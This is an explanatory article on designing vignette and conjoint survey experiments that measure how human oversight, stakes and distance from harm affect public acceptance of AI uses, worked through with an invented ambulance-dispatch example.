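# Vignette and conjoint experiments on what makes AI uses acceptable to the public

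## How a factorial vignette experiment works

A factorial vignette experiment is a survey in which people judge short descriptions of a situation while a computer randomly varies several features of each description. Researchers estimate how much a feature affects opinion by comparing judgments of descriptions with and without it. A conjoint experiment works the same way but usually presents the descriptions as tables, often two side by side, and asks respondents to choose. Sociologists and marketing researchers have used such experiments since the 1970s, and political scientists adopted them widely in the 2010s. Researchers now use both forms to learn which features of an artificial intelligence (AI) system make the public willing to accept it. They often study whether a person checks the AI's output (human oversight), how bad the result is if the AI is wrong (stakes), and how many further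 steps lie between the output and a possible injury or loss (distance from harm).

### Why a plain question is not enough

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they accept "AI in hospitals", and 55 per cent say yes. One respondent may have pictured software that books appointments, another a program that reads scans while a radiologist double-checks, and a third a machine that sets drug doses on its own. The 55 per cent averages over all these uses, so it can't show what people think of any one of them. Asking respondents to explain their answers is a weak remedy. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of governance researchers, warns that people may not report accurately or truthfully how a piece of information affects their support.

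An experiment that compares two versions of a story can show that a change to the story matters, but often not which part of the change matters. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) illustrates this with an earlier study of immigration news, which replaced a Russian-born immigrant with a Mexican-born one by changing his face, name and country of origin. Readers who see a different name may also assume a different education, language or religion, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Similarly, a researcher who compared a supervised appointment scheduler with an unsupervised dosing machine couldn't tell whether people were responding to the supervision or the task.

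One solution is to change a single word, as when a survey asks half its respondents about "low-skilled" immigrants and half about "high-skilled" ones. This isolates that feature's effect, but it tests only one feature per survey, and people may judge differently when they focus on one feature than when they weigh several.

### Varying several features at once

Take an invented ambulance service that is thinking of using AI. A researcher writes two descriptions:

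> **Service A.** An AI forecasts next week's emergency calls, and managers use the forecast to plan shifts. A staff member must approve each forecast. If the AI is wrong, patients with minor injuries may wait longer.

> **Service B.** An AI decides which ambulance answers each emergency call. Nobody checks its decisions. If the AI is wrong, a patient may die.

Someone who finds A more acceptable could be reacting to any of three differences. To separate them, the researcher can have a computer randomly and independently pick one version of each feature for every description a respondent reads. Each feature has two versions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible descriptions. About half of the descriptions in which staff must approve the output will then concern forecasting and half dispatch, and about half will mention minor injuries and half a death. The same is true of the descriptions in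 which nobody checks the output, so the two groups are similar in everything but the approval step. If descriptions with approval average 4.6 on a seven-point scale and those without it average 3.9 (invented numbers again), the gap of 0.7 is the effect of approval, apart from chance variation. The researcher can then regroup the same ratings by stakes and by distance from harm to estimate those effects.

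Outside a survey, the features of AI uses tend to be correlated, since organisations often put more checks on systems that could kill someone. Varying the features at random removes these correlations, which muddle comparisons in real life. Smith (1986) gave this as a main advantage of the method in *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes*, a report on a large American social survey.

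Researchers mostly use the same few terms, with some variation between disciplines. An attribute is a feature that the researcher varies, such as human oversight; Smith called it a "dimension", and others call it a "factor". A level is one of the values an attribute can take, such as "a member of staff must approve each forecast". A profile is a complete description with one level for every attribute, and a vignette is a profile written as a short story.

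In a rating task, respondents score each profile, and in a forced choice they must pick one of two. Many studies use both. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) showed 503 American online workers 15 tables each. Every table described two imaginary Democratic candidates on ten attributes, and the workers rated each candidate from 1 to 7 and chose one.

Ratings and forced choices usually agree, but they measure different things. In a similar experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues, respondents rated candidates who earned $5.1 million a year slightly lower than candidates who earned $32,000 (by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet chose them about as often. The difference can matter much more for questions of acceptability, because exactly one of every two profiles wins a forced choice, so the average profile wins half the time whatever people think. The choices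 could look the same whether every respondent found every version of the invented ambulance system intolerable or welcomed them all.

### What random assignment does and does not license

A computer assigns the profiles at random, so the one a respondent sees is unrelated to their age, politics or opinion of machines. People who read that staff approve the AI's output are therefore similar, on average, to those who read that nobody does. Apart from random noise, the words that changed must have caused any difference in their answers.

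The findings apply to the description of an AI system, which leaves out some of the system's features, and readers fill in what is missing. If told that staff approve each output, some may infer that the service is well funded or that the software is new and unreliable, and the measured effect of staff approval then includes the effect of that inference. Bansak and colleagues call this masking, when an attribute in the description picks up the effect of one that the researcher left out. Adding attributes reduces masking but makes the task more tiring, and tired respondents begin to answer carelessly.

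Each respondent judges only a subset of the vignettes, because the full set soon becomes too large for one person, as Atzmüller and Steiner (2010) point out in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*. The survey that Smith analysed is an extreme case. Its vignettes described poor families with young children on ten attributes, and respondents said what each family's weekly income should be, including any public assistance. The attributes allowed 270,000 different families. With 1,470 respondents judging seven such vignettes each, the survey could cover at most 10,290 of them, under 4 per cent. That is enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute, because every level still appears many times in combination with different levels of the other attributes, but it is far too few to say much about any particular family.

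### From fair pay to causal inference

The sociologist Peter Rossi devised the factorial survey. As Guillermina Jasso recounts in the summary of a talk at NYU Shanghai, the idea of showing people vignettes of fictitious families came from Rossi's dissertation adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld, and Rossi later saw that he could combine the control of a factorial experiment with the richness of a social survey. The dissertation dates from 1951, but the analysis required more computing power than most researchers had, and the method was little used until the 1970s, when Rossi, Jasso and others revived it to study questions such as what earnings people consider fair. Respondents could find the method difficult. In Smith's survey, nearly 6 per cent completed none of the vignettes, and others set a family's income below what it already had, mostly, judging by the pretests, because they had misread the task.

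Conjoint analysis developed separately. The name comes from mathematical psychology, where Luce and Tukey published a theory of "conjoint measurement" in 1964. Green and Rao brought it to marketing in 1971. It appealed to companies because having customers judge hotels or cars on paper is cheaper than building them. Marketing researchers generally showed people a small, systematically chosen set of profiles and then fitted a statistical model of how consumers decide, so the quality of the results depended on the quality of the model.

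Hainmueller and colleagues proposed doing without a model of how respondents decide. They described conjoint analysis in terms of potential outcomes, in which each respondent has an answer they would give to each possible set of profiles, and the experimenter observes only the answers to the sets shown. They then defined the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the outcome when one level of an attribute replaces another, taken over the levels of the other attributes. Under three assumptions, researchers can estimate this effect without knowing whether respondents calculate, follow a rule of thumb or go by first impressions.

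The first assumption is that a respondent would give the same answer to the same pair of profiles wherever it came in the survey and whatever came before or after it. In the ambulance example, this would fail if a profile that mentions a death made the next one look harmless. Hainmueller and colleagues tested the assumption on their own immigration experiment, in which Americans chose between imaginary applicants for admission in five successive pairs. Applicants who needed an interpreter received 13 to 19 percentage points less support than fluent English speakers, depending on the pair, and the differences between pairs were no larger than chance would produce. If the assumption fails, researchers can use only each person's first task, which discards most of their data.

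The second assumption is that swapping the left-hand and right-hand profiles leaves the choice unchanged. The interpreter penalty was 15 points in the first position and 17 in the second, a difference that chance could again explain.

The third is random assignment, which the researcher guarantees by design. It also requires that every combination under study have some chance of appearing. Hainmueller and colleagues excluded research scientists without any college education as implausible, so they could not estimate how the lower levels of education would affect support for a research scientist. Likewise, an AI researcher who excludes odd combinations of oversight and stakes cannot estimate how the excluded levels of oversight would affect support at those stakes.

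These checks are useful but rather weak, since failing to detect a difference does not show that none exists. The assumptions also do not require people to answer sincerely or to behave as they say they would. Treischl and Wolbring (2021), in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, reviewed studies published from 1982 to 2018 and found that the method was spreading quickly across fields, but that issues of social desirability, realism and the prediction of behaviour were still unresolved.

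### Three different questions about acceptance

Random assignment can explain why answers differ, but not which kind of acceptance they measure, and writing on AI often uses "acceptance" for three different things. A person may think society should permit a use, prefer one system to another while disliking both, or be willing to use a system or be subject to it. Being subject to a system differs from choosing to use it, since someone who has dialled an emergency number cannot shop around. For the invented ambulance service, the three questions might be "Should ambulance services be allowed to do this?", "Which of these two should the service adopt?" and "Would you be content for your own call to be handled this way?" None of these is a question of fact, such as whether the system is safe. *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* (Jasso, 2006) distinguishes beliefs about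 what is from judgments of what ought to be, though vignettes can be used to study either.

*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked people both whether an AI should be developed and whether they would use it. Of the 100 respondents who judged AI in professional roles, about 63 would have let developers build an AI telemarketer, but only about 46 would have used one. About 38 favoured developing an AI primary-school teacher, while about 43 would have used one. Averaged over all five professional roles, both questions gave the same result, 59 per cent, so the average alone would have hidden these differences.

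### Rating fixed uses instead

The study by Mun and colleagues used a different method, in which people rate fixed descriptions of AI uses. Each of the 197 respondents judged five of ten uses. Five of the ten were jobs, from telemarketer to lawyer, chosen to cover a range of education requirements. The other five were personal health tools, from one that suggests healthier foods to one that gives medical assessments, chosen to cover the risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. Respondents also gave reasons for their judgments and named a condition that would change their minds.

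Support for development fell by roughly five percentage points with each step up the five-level risk scale. This drop may not be due to the stakes alone, because a medical adviser differs from a recipe helper in many ways besides the harm it could do: a doctor normally does the job, the user is probably worried, and the advice is harder to check. The risk category stands for a bundle of differences, much as the immigrant's name did.

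In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 12 uses from a list of 100. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then scored its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average scores ran from 1.31, for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant. The researchers fitted a model to 99 uses, predicted the average acceptability of the hundredth from the share of people who had ticked each quality, and repeated this for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability.

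That is a remarkable fit, but it concerns averages, and differences between uses accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings. The same people also supplied both the ticks and the scores, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked "risky" to match. When Eriksson and colleagues recalculated the qualities, giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the share explained fell by about half, to 46.6 per cent. This adjustment may have removed some of the real relationship, because people can reject a use because they see more risk in it. Still, the two groups agreed only weakly about which uses bring benefit (a correlation of 0.20, against 0.69 for risk), which suggests that people partly use "beneficial" to mean that they approve.

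Even a perfect prediction of this kind would not give the ambulance service the answer it needs. Perceived risk and reduced accountability are impressions, which a manager cannot change directly, but a manager can add an approval step. To measure how much that step affects acceptance, a researcher has to show people the same system with and without it, and no respondent in either 2025 study saw both versions.

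The fixed lists are good for identifying which features deserve an experiment. Eriksson and colleagues began with twelve candidate qualities and used a pilot survey to cut them to five. Mun and colleagues collected conditions from respondents, one of whom would have accepted an AI that interviews people for government benefits if it were "only used to read and screen applications but not for making decisions". That condition could go almost unchanged into a vignette, but it alters two attributes at once because a person now makes the decision and the AI's output leads less directly to the applicant's loss.

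## Describing human oversight, stakes and distance from harm as separate attributes

Researchers usually define human oversight and distance from harm in ways that overlap. A reviewer who has to approve an AI's output also adds a step between that output and any harm. Adding a reviewer to a vignette raises both attributes, so no wording can raise oversight alone.

### Leaving the reviewer out of the count

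One way to separate distance from oversight is to measure distance by counting only the steps that would turn the output into a result if the reviewer approved everything. Oversight then covers the people whose job is to accept, reject or correct the output, and distance covers everyone and everything else. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes oversight personnel from users, who merely operate the system. A manager who plans shifts from a forecast is a user, but is also an overseer if they have to sign off the forecast first.

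This rule tells the researcher how to label the profiles, but respondents may count steps differently, and an approval step may still make the harm seem more remote to them. To find out how much of the effect comes from the extra step, a researcher could add a version in which a clerk reads the AI's choice out over the radio without judging it. If the clerk raises acceptance as much as a reviewer does, people are not responding to the checking. Extra steps may even make people less lenient. Frenga, Schweitzera and McCrea (2024) argue in *Reversal of Fortune* that people sometimes see the extra steps between a careless act and an injury as chances to prevent it, and blame the careless person more for missing them.

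A vignette's wording can change human oversight and distance from harm together, even in a study that isn't about distance. Zinopoulos, Fahmi and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human Implication for AI-Supported Decisions Over Perception of Trust*, gave 103 people 20 short stories about generative AI. In one, the owner of a new pastry business needs a logo. In the low-involvement version, the AI generates a logo and the owner uses it instantly. In the high-involvement version, the AI generates several, the owner picks one, and a friend who is a graphic designer gives an opinion. The second version adds a choice, another person and a further step, any of which could cause a difference in responses. Greater involvement raised people's sense of control but had no detectable effect on how appropriate they thought it was for the AI to decide. I would not read much into the null result, because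 the reported degrees of freedom imply that each test included only about half the participants, and the average appropriateness score was higher with more involvement in four of the five domains.

Differences in stakes are hard to separate from differences in task, as with the health tools that Mun and colleagues studied. In *Balancing automation and discretion* (2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk for a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, dealing with social housing. For each person, the AI decided alone, decided under human supervision, or advised a human who decided. There were no statistically significant effects, but even a large difference between the tasks would have been hard to attribute to the stakes, since housing decisions depend far more on a person's circumstances than renewing a card does.

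Describing severity separately from likelihood also helps. Stakes do not include how often the AI is wrong, and respondents will guess the error rate if the profile omits it.

### The ambulance table

For the invented ambulance service, a researcher might write three levels for each attribute.

| Attribute | Level | Wording in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from harm | Far | The AI forecasts how many calls each station will get on each shift next week. Managers staff the shifts to match. |
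| | Middle | The AI ranks incoming emergency calls by urgency. Dispatchers send ambulances in that order. |
| | Near | The AI picks the next ambulance for each emergency call. The ambulance leaves on that instruction. |
| Stakes | Low | If the AI is wrong, a patient could spend longer in discomfort. |
| | Medium | If the AI is wrong, a patient could suffer a lasting injury. |
| | High | If the AI is wrong, a patient could die. |
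| Human oversight | None | Nobody checks the AI's work. |
| | Afterwards | A supervisor reviews a sample of the AI's work afterwards. |
| | Before use | A supervisor must approve each piece of the AI's work before anyone acts on it. |

The distance levels name a specific job because respondents told only that "the service uses AI in dispatch" could picture very different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for naming specific uses. It covers military systems from target recommendation to office administration and argues that an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another.

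The second sentence of each distance level describes what people do with the output and deliberately gives them no discretion. If managers "considered" the forecast, they would be overseeing it, which would contradict the oversight level in which nobody checks the output. This wording makes the staff sound a little robotic. The forecast covers each station and shift because a supervisor could not sample from a single weekly figure. The AI "picks" an ambulance rather than "decides" which one goes because "decides" would fit poorly in profiles where a supervisor must approve the choice.

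Profiles also state the lowest level of oversight in its own sentence. If some profiles mentioned a supervisor and the rest left oversight out, the respondents who read each kind would differ in what they were prompted to think about as well as in what they believed. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) treats giving a piece of information to only some respondents as a change in attention.

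### Twenty-seven combinations

Three attributes with three levels each make 27 profiles. Whether a profile is believable depends mostly on what the AI does and what an error causes, so each cell below covers three profiles, one for each level of oversight.

| What the AI does | Discomfort | Lasting injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts demand | Believable | Believable | Doubtful |
| Ranks calls | Implausible | Believable | Believable |
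| Picks ambulances | Implausible | Believable | Believable |

Eighteen profiles are believable, three are doubtful and six are implausible. The three are doubtful because a poor forecast can kill someone, but readers have to imagine how, such as a short-staffed shift on a busy night making an ambulance late. The six are implausible because emergency calls are ranked in case some callers are dying, so few readers will believe that a wrong ranking could at worst prolong someone's discomfort.

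None of the 27 profiles needs to be ruled out because of its level of oversight. An AI that sends ambulances to dying patients with nobody checking would be rare in practice, but readers can easily picture it, and removing it would lose the case people worry about most. Rare profiles therefore need different treatment from incoherent ones. In some settings, though, a level of oversight is impossible. *FCA Public*, a plan for an experiment on predictive models in public decisions, describes its high-stakes setting as one that cannot be fully automated, so a profile with no human involved would be incoherent there.

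Keeping all 27 profiles leaves the attributes uncorrelated, which makes the analysis simple. But a third of the profiles are hard to believe, and respondents who don't believe a profile will mentally change it to something more plausible. Someone who reads that a wrongly chosen ambulance causes only discomfort may answer as if it could cause worse, which shrinks the measured effect of stakes.

Dropping the implausible profiles creates a correlation between stakes and distance, which random assignment was supposed to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acceptance averages 5.0 when an error causes discomfort, 4.5 when it causes lasting injury and 4.0 when it causes death, whatever the AI does, so distance has no effect. Without the six implausible profiles, forecasting still appears with all three results and averages 4.5, but ambulance-picking appears only with injury and death and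 averages 4.25. Comparing these averages directly gives a distance effect of 0.25 that doesn't exist. Comparing the two uses only at injury and death removes this error. If the three doubtful profiles were dropped as well, lasting injury would be the only result that all three uses share, and the comparison of forecasting with the other uses would rest on that alone.

Rewording the attributes can let researchers keep every combination. They might set the stakes by the type of call, so that the service uses the system only for minor injuries, badly broken limbs or suspected heart attacks. An AI that picks ambulances for sprained ankles is believable, and so is one that forecasts heart attacks badly enough to leave a patient without a crew nearby. But heart patients also gain more than others when the AI gets it right, so the stakes attribute now raises the benefit along with the harm. Researchers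 who surveyed people in nine countries about military AI went further and wrote a different application for every combination, so each application could introduce its own peculiarities.

For the ambulance study, I would first reword the profiles, then show all 27 to a small pretest sample and drop only those that people still don't believe.

### What respondents fill in for themselves

Even a believable profile omits details, and respondents may infer some of them from the oversight sentence. For instance, they may assume that a service would leave only very accurate software unchecked. The measured effect of the oversight sentence includes any such inferences.

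Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that two wordings must meet to avoid this. Let Z be the wording that the researcher varies, with Z = 1 for "a supervisor must approve" and Z = 0 for "nobody checks". Let B be what a respondent believes about some background feature, such as how often the AI is wrong. The two wordings are information equivalent if, for every respondent,

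B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0).

The assumption is that changing the sentence about human oversight changes what people believe about supervision without changing their other relevant beliefs. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because people make their guesses about unstated details only after they start reading.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that approval by itself raises acceptance by 1.0 point and that each extra error per 100 cases lowers it by 0.1. If respondents assume the AI is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 when they read that nobody checks it, but in 5 out of 100 when they read about approval, the difference in assumed errors reduces the measured effect of approval by 0.3, to 0.7. If respondents instead assumed that only careless services leave an AI unchecked, the survey would overstate the effect.

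Dafoe and colleagues expected people to base such guesses on what usually goes with the stated fact in real life. They tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read that a country was developing nuclear weapons. A random half were told that it was a democracy and the rest that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They asked what these features had been ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat them as results of the current government. In the plainest version of the story, the two groups' answers differed on all ten questions, in the direction expected from real democracies.

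They also compared ways to keep respondents from inferring other facts about the country. Telling respondents that the situation was general, and not about any specific country, did not help. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength narrowed the differences in beliefs about those features and related ones such as joint military exercises, but rarely eliminated them. Large differences remained in beliefs about religion and region. The most effective method was to make the form of government depend on chance. In that version, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived, and democracy continued, or died, and the army took over. Respondents then had less reason to infer anything else from the form of government.

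All three versions led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy. So a failure of information equivalence doesn't always overturn a finding, but a researcher can't tell from the finding alone whether it has. Dafoe and colleagues report that only 14 per cent of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

### Remedies and what they cost

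The ambulance profiles could all state that the AI is wrong in 3 cases out of 100. This must be the error rate before anyone checks. If the profiles gave the same rate after checking for every level of oversight, they would imply that the supervisor catches nothing, which removes the main reason for having one. Dafoe and colleagues warn more generally that fixing a fact that the attribute would change in real life can add bias. Stating a rate also makes the results specific to that rate, and it doesn't stop respondents from guessing about other things, such as cost.

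Researchers can make a fact that respondents would otherwise infer into its own attribute. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, varied human involvement, accuracy and cost separately in a conjoint experiment on permit applications. This shows how much each matters when people know the others. In the ambulance study, adding an error rate with three levels would raise the number of profiles from 27 to 81, and adding cost with three levels would raise it to 243. Respondents would have more to read, and a numerical error rate may draw their attention away from supervision. Adding attributes also creates more combinations that nobody believes, which Dafoe and colleagues call the plausibility constraint. Their example is a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials.

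After the profiles, the survey can ask respondents what they assumed about the AI, such as how often it was wrong before anyone checked it or how much testing it had before the service bought it. A supervisor could not have affected either, so the answers ought to be the same at every level of oversight. If they differ, the researcher learns the direction of the bias in the estimated effect of oversight, and perhaps its rough size. These questions take time, and they don't correct the bias. Adjusting the estimate for the answers is risky because only the descriptions were randomly assigned, not the assumptions, and respondents who assume an accurate AI may differ from the rest in many other ways.

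The accident method can also be used in the ambulance example. The profile could say that the service has trained supervisors for only half its control rooms and assigned them by lottery, then say whether this room got one. Respondents should then have no reason to infer that the software is better where there is no supervisor. But a lottery can also convey unintended information. When Dafoe and colleagues used one to allocate subsidised childcare in a story about a firm, differences in background beliefs shrank but remained, possibly because respondents who read about a win assumed that more places were available. Stating the odds might have helped. A lottery also limits the finding to services that would ration supervision by chance, and some respondents may dislike the lottery more than the missing supervisor.

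### A reviewer in name only

The oversight levels in the table, such as "a supervisor must approve each piece of the AI's work", specify when a supervisor reviews the work but not whether that review could be effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must know that they may override the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, be able to overrule it without harming their careers when managers count throughput, and see its confidence and limits when they decide.

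When a vignette leaves out the conditions of human oversight, respondents will probably assume favourable ones. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, lists reasons why adding a person can make people more comfortable with AI. They may expect the person to catch errors, consider individual circumstances, explain the decision, listen to an appeal or take responsibility afterwards. But a doctor who cannot change the AI's treatment plan cannot act on an appeal, and one who is less accurate than the AI may not know which of its plans to reject. In the article's invented example, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and doctors are right 80 per cent of the time.

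So two respondents can give the same rating to "a supervisor must approve" while picturing quite different supervisors. Some evidence suggests that the picture matters more than the label. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) reports two experiments on AI-generated investment research. In the first, people read an identical report under four labels and found it least credible when it was credited to AI under human supervision, although the labels made little difference overall. In the second, the belief that someone competent had reviewed the work was the strongest link between the source and credibility. But competence does not always explain the appeal of a human. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that people were drawn to advice with a human involved for reasons other than a belief that it was better. If that holds for ambulances,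 much of the supervisor's appeal would remain even when an error rate is stated.

One way to make respondents picture more similar supervisors is to describe a capable one at both oversight levels that include a supervisor, such as "an experienced dispatcher, who can see the caller's details and change the AI's choice". The estimate then applies to strong oversight. It does not show that people would be as accepting of a service whose supervisor is rushed and can only press a button.

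Making the supervisor's authority a separate attribute produces contradictory profiles that pair "nobody checks" with "the supervisor can overrule the AI". A fourth oversight level avoids this. It might read: "A supervisor must approve each piece of the AI's work, but has ten seconds for each and sees only the AI's recommendation." This increases the number of profiles from 27 to 36 and lets the researcher test whether people value approval itself or only approval that could change something. Interviewees in the kiosk study said they wanted meaningful rather than symbolic oversight, but a survey that offers only one kind of supervisor can't show whether the wider public draws the same distinction.

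Respondents may also infer that human approval takes time, which is a drawback when someone is waiting for an ambulance. A real approval step would slow the service down, so the estimated effect of approval should include this delay. A profile that ruled out the delay would describe a better system than anyone could run.

### Other kinds of distance

In the ambulance table, distance from harm means the number of causal steps to the harm. Moral psychologists have studied several other things under similar names, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

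Much of this work examines physical closeness and bodily force, with stories in which someone must harm one person to save others. *Moral judgment reloaded* validated a set of such dilemmas and found people less willing to cause the harm when the story described it as close and personal. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force, meaning roughly that the agent uses their own body on the victim, affected judgments in every cultural group. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* reports a study that held the action constant and varied only how far away the victim seemed. People were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a greater number when that person seemed farther away.

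None of the ambulance profiles involve anyone pushing anyone, so these effects, however widespread, are weak evidence about whether ranking calls is more acceptable than picking ambulances. An AI use can also be physically far from harm but causally close to it. Software that recommends military targets, for example, may run in an office far from the front and still be one approval away from a strike.

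Psychological distance, meaning how close a person feels to someone or something, is different from distance from harm. In *Who is more trustworthy?* (Chen, Wang and Qiu, 2026), people who viewed a medical triage conversation felt closer to a human doctor than to an AI, and this accounted for part of their greater trust in the human. Giving the AI more human traits narrowed the gap. That study measured distance from the adviser, and a caller could feel close to a chatty dispatch system even if its output were many steps from any injury.

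The evidence on causal steps themselves is more modest. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* describes three experiments with 1,302 participants, in which people judged an action more leniently when a longer chain of events, or weaker links, connected it to the harm. The effect was small once the researchers controlled for confounds in earlier studies, and foreseeability seemed to drive it. In a related thesis, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, Engelmann (2022) explains that a chain can make the connection between action and harm look weaker, so people think the agent was less able to foresee the outcome.

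This creates a problem for the ambulance table. Every profile, including those about forecasts, states what could happen to a patient if the AI is wrong. The stakes sentence makes the harm foreseeable at every distance, which may remove much of what makes distance matter. A small effect of distance may therefore not mean that the public doesn't care about it. One check is to show a separate group the distance and oversight sentences without the stakes sentence. People in that group will guess at the stakes, and will presumably guess lower ones for forecasts, so this check gives up control of the stakes in order to see how much stating them reduces the effect of distance.

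### Trying out the wording

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether respondents took in what the researcher varied. The ambulance study would need at least three, asking how likely it is that someone would stop a mistake before it took effect, how bad the result of a mistake could be, and how directly a mistake would lead to that result. The approval sentence should change answers to the first question a lot and answers to the third much less. If it changes answers to the third as much as the distance sentences do, respondents are still counting the supervisor as a step between the mistake and the harm, despite the researcher's definition.

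A manipulation check can also help interpret the size of an effect. Suppose that 90 per cent of people who read the approval sentence believe that a person checks each output, and that 10 per cent of those who read "nobody checks" believe this. The sentence then changed the belief of 80 per cent of respondents. If it raised average acceptance by 0.7, the effect among those whose belief changed is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.9. This calculation is valid only if the sentence affected acceptance solely through that belief, so a failure of information equivalence invalidates the estimate too.

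These questions belong in a pretest, or after the last profile in the main survey. If they followed every profile, respondents would soon work out which features the researcher was varying and start looking for them.

Pretests also catch problems unrelated to the concepts. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a vignette survey, ran one informal pilot and four formal ones. Students who compared formats preferred plain text, and the first formal pilot tested plain vignettes against a version with notes that identified the factors. In the second, participants had to spend at least five seconds on each vignette. The survey took notably longer and participants liked it less, so the researchers dropped the rule and recorded reading times instead. Internal trials had suggested a length of 10 to 15 minutes, but most participants needed 16 to 24, and the researchers raised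 the payment from $3 to $4.

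## Choosing the task, the number of judgments and the respondents

Once the wording is ready, the researcher must decide how to present the profiles, how many each person will judge, and who will judge them. These choices can change the results a good deal. A longer table can halve an effect, and a badly chosen short list of profiles can make an effect impossible to interpret.

### Text or table

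A table gives each attribute its own row, so respondents can compare features quickly. A short text is closer to how people would hear about an ambulance service's plans in the news. Bansak and colleagues describe a Swiss study that compared both formats with the results of real votes on citizenship applications. The texts produced effects in the same direction as the tables but consistently closer to zero, apparently because the tables kept people more engaged. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, which describes free software for conjoint surveys, cautions that people reading a table may judge each row by itself without picturing the whole system, or look at one or two rows and skip the rest.

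Tables also let the researcher shuffle the rows, so that no attribute gains from always being at the top. Bansak and colleagues advise shuffling once for each respondent and then keeping that order, because a new order on every screen is tiring. However, *Ordering Effects versus Cognitive Burden* points out that complete shuffling separates rows that belong together. In the invented ambulance study, "a supervisor must approve each piece of the AI's work" makes little sense to someone who hasn't yet read what the AI does. The researcher could keep the AI's job in the top row and shuffle only stakes and oversight.

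Brauner's software can also have a language model turn each profile into a story of three to five sentences. This saves work, but a story that long contains more than three facts, and the extra ones may differ between versions. A researcher could read the stories for all 27 ambulance profiles and remove these differences, but that would be impractical with thousands of profiles.

### One profile or two, a rating or a choice

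Political scientists mostly show profiles in pairs, and in the Swiss comparison pairs did better than single profiles. Pairs suit questions about which of two systems a service should adopt, but the public usually faces a single proposal. A table that puts "a supervisor must approve" beside "nobody checks" also makes the study's purpose rather obvious, which may encourage socially desirable answers.

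Researchers who show respondents a pair of profiles can ask them to choose one, rate each, or do both. Bansak and colleagues see merit in each format, since a forced choice may make people think harder about trade-offs, while a rating lets them approve or reject every profile.

A forced choice cannot show that people reject both profiles, so a study of acceptability needs a yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Should an ambulance service be allowed to use this system?" Researchers can also include the forced choice and randomise which question comes first.

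Researchers should be careful about excluding people who give every profile the same rating. *AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021) asked Germans to rate eight versions of an AI system that detects tax fraud. The researchers removed 104 people, nearly 9 per cent, who gave all eight the same score, because they showed no preference between the versions. Some of them had probably just clicked through. But anyone who sincerely gave every version the lowest score clearly found them all unacceptable, and a study of acceptability should report how many people gave only the lowest score.

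### How many judgments and how many attributes

Asking each person for a single judgment keeps earlier profiles from influencing later ones and makes it hard for respondents to guess what the experiment varies, but it is expensive. A thousand people who each judge eight pairs rate 16,000 profiles, and collecting those ratings one per person would take 16,000 people. However, respondents asked for many judgments may put in just enough effort to get through, which survey researchers call satisficing.

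The evidence on satisficing is reassuring, at least for people who take many surveys. Bansak and colleagues had more than 6,500 people choose between imaginary presidential candidates, and report that members of two online panels could complete 30 tasks without a detectable loss of quality. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a candidate's education changed the chance of being chosen by 18.6 percentage points in the first task, 15.2 in the second and 14.0 in the thirtieth. The effect of party fell from 26.3 points to 23.8 and then 23.3. Most of each decline came between the first and second tasks.

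The effect of adding attributes is harder to study, because an extra row lengthens the task but may also give respondents information that changes how they read the other rows. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the breaking point?*, separated these effects with filler rows. They first showed people four core attributes of a candidate and asked them to guess other facts, such as which nineteenth-century president was a relative. A fact could serve as filler if the core attributes shifted the guesses by no more than seven percentage points. Later rounds added untested items that seemed equally unrelated to the core attributes.

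With no filler rows, Mechanical Turk workers were 19.8 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party. With up to 35 filler rows, that effect never fell below 14.7 points. On a second panel, the effect of agreeing with the candidate about same-sex marriage fell from 19.0 points to 12.2 with 35 filler rows.

Filler rows shrank the measured effects more when they described things that might matter to respondents. In a parallel experiment on hotel rooms, with fillers such as the material of the pillows, the effect of an ocean view was 17.5 points with no filler rows, 14.1 with six and 8.2 with eighteen. The other effects shrank at about the same rate, so the attributes kept their order of importance. Researchers can therefore compare attributes within a long table, but an effect from a four-row table may not be comparable with one from a twenty-two-row table.

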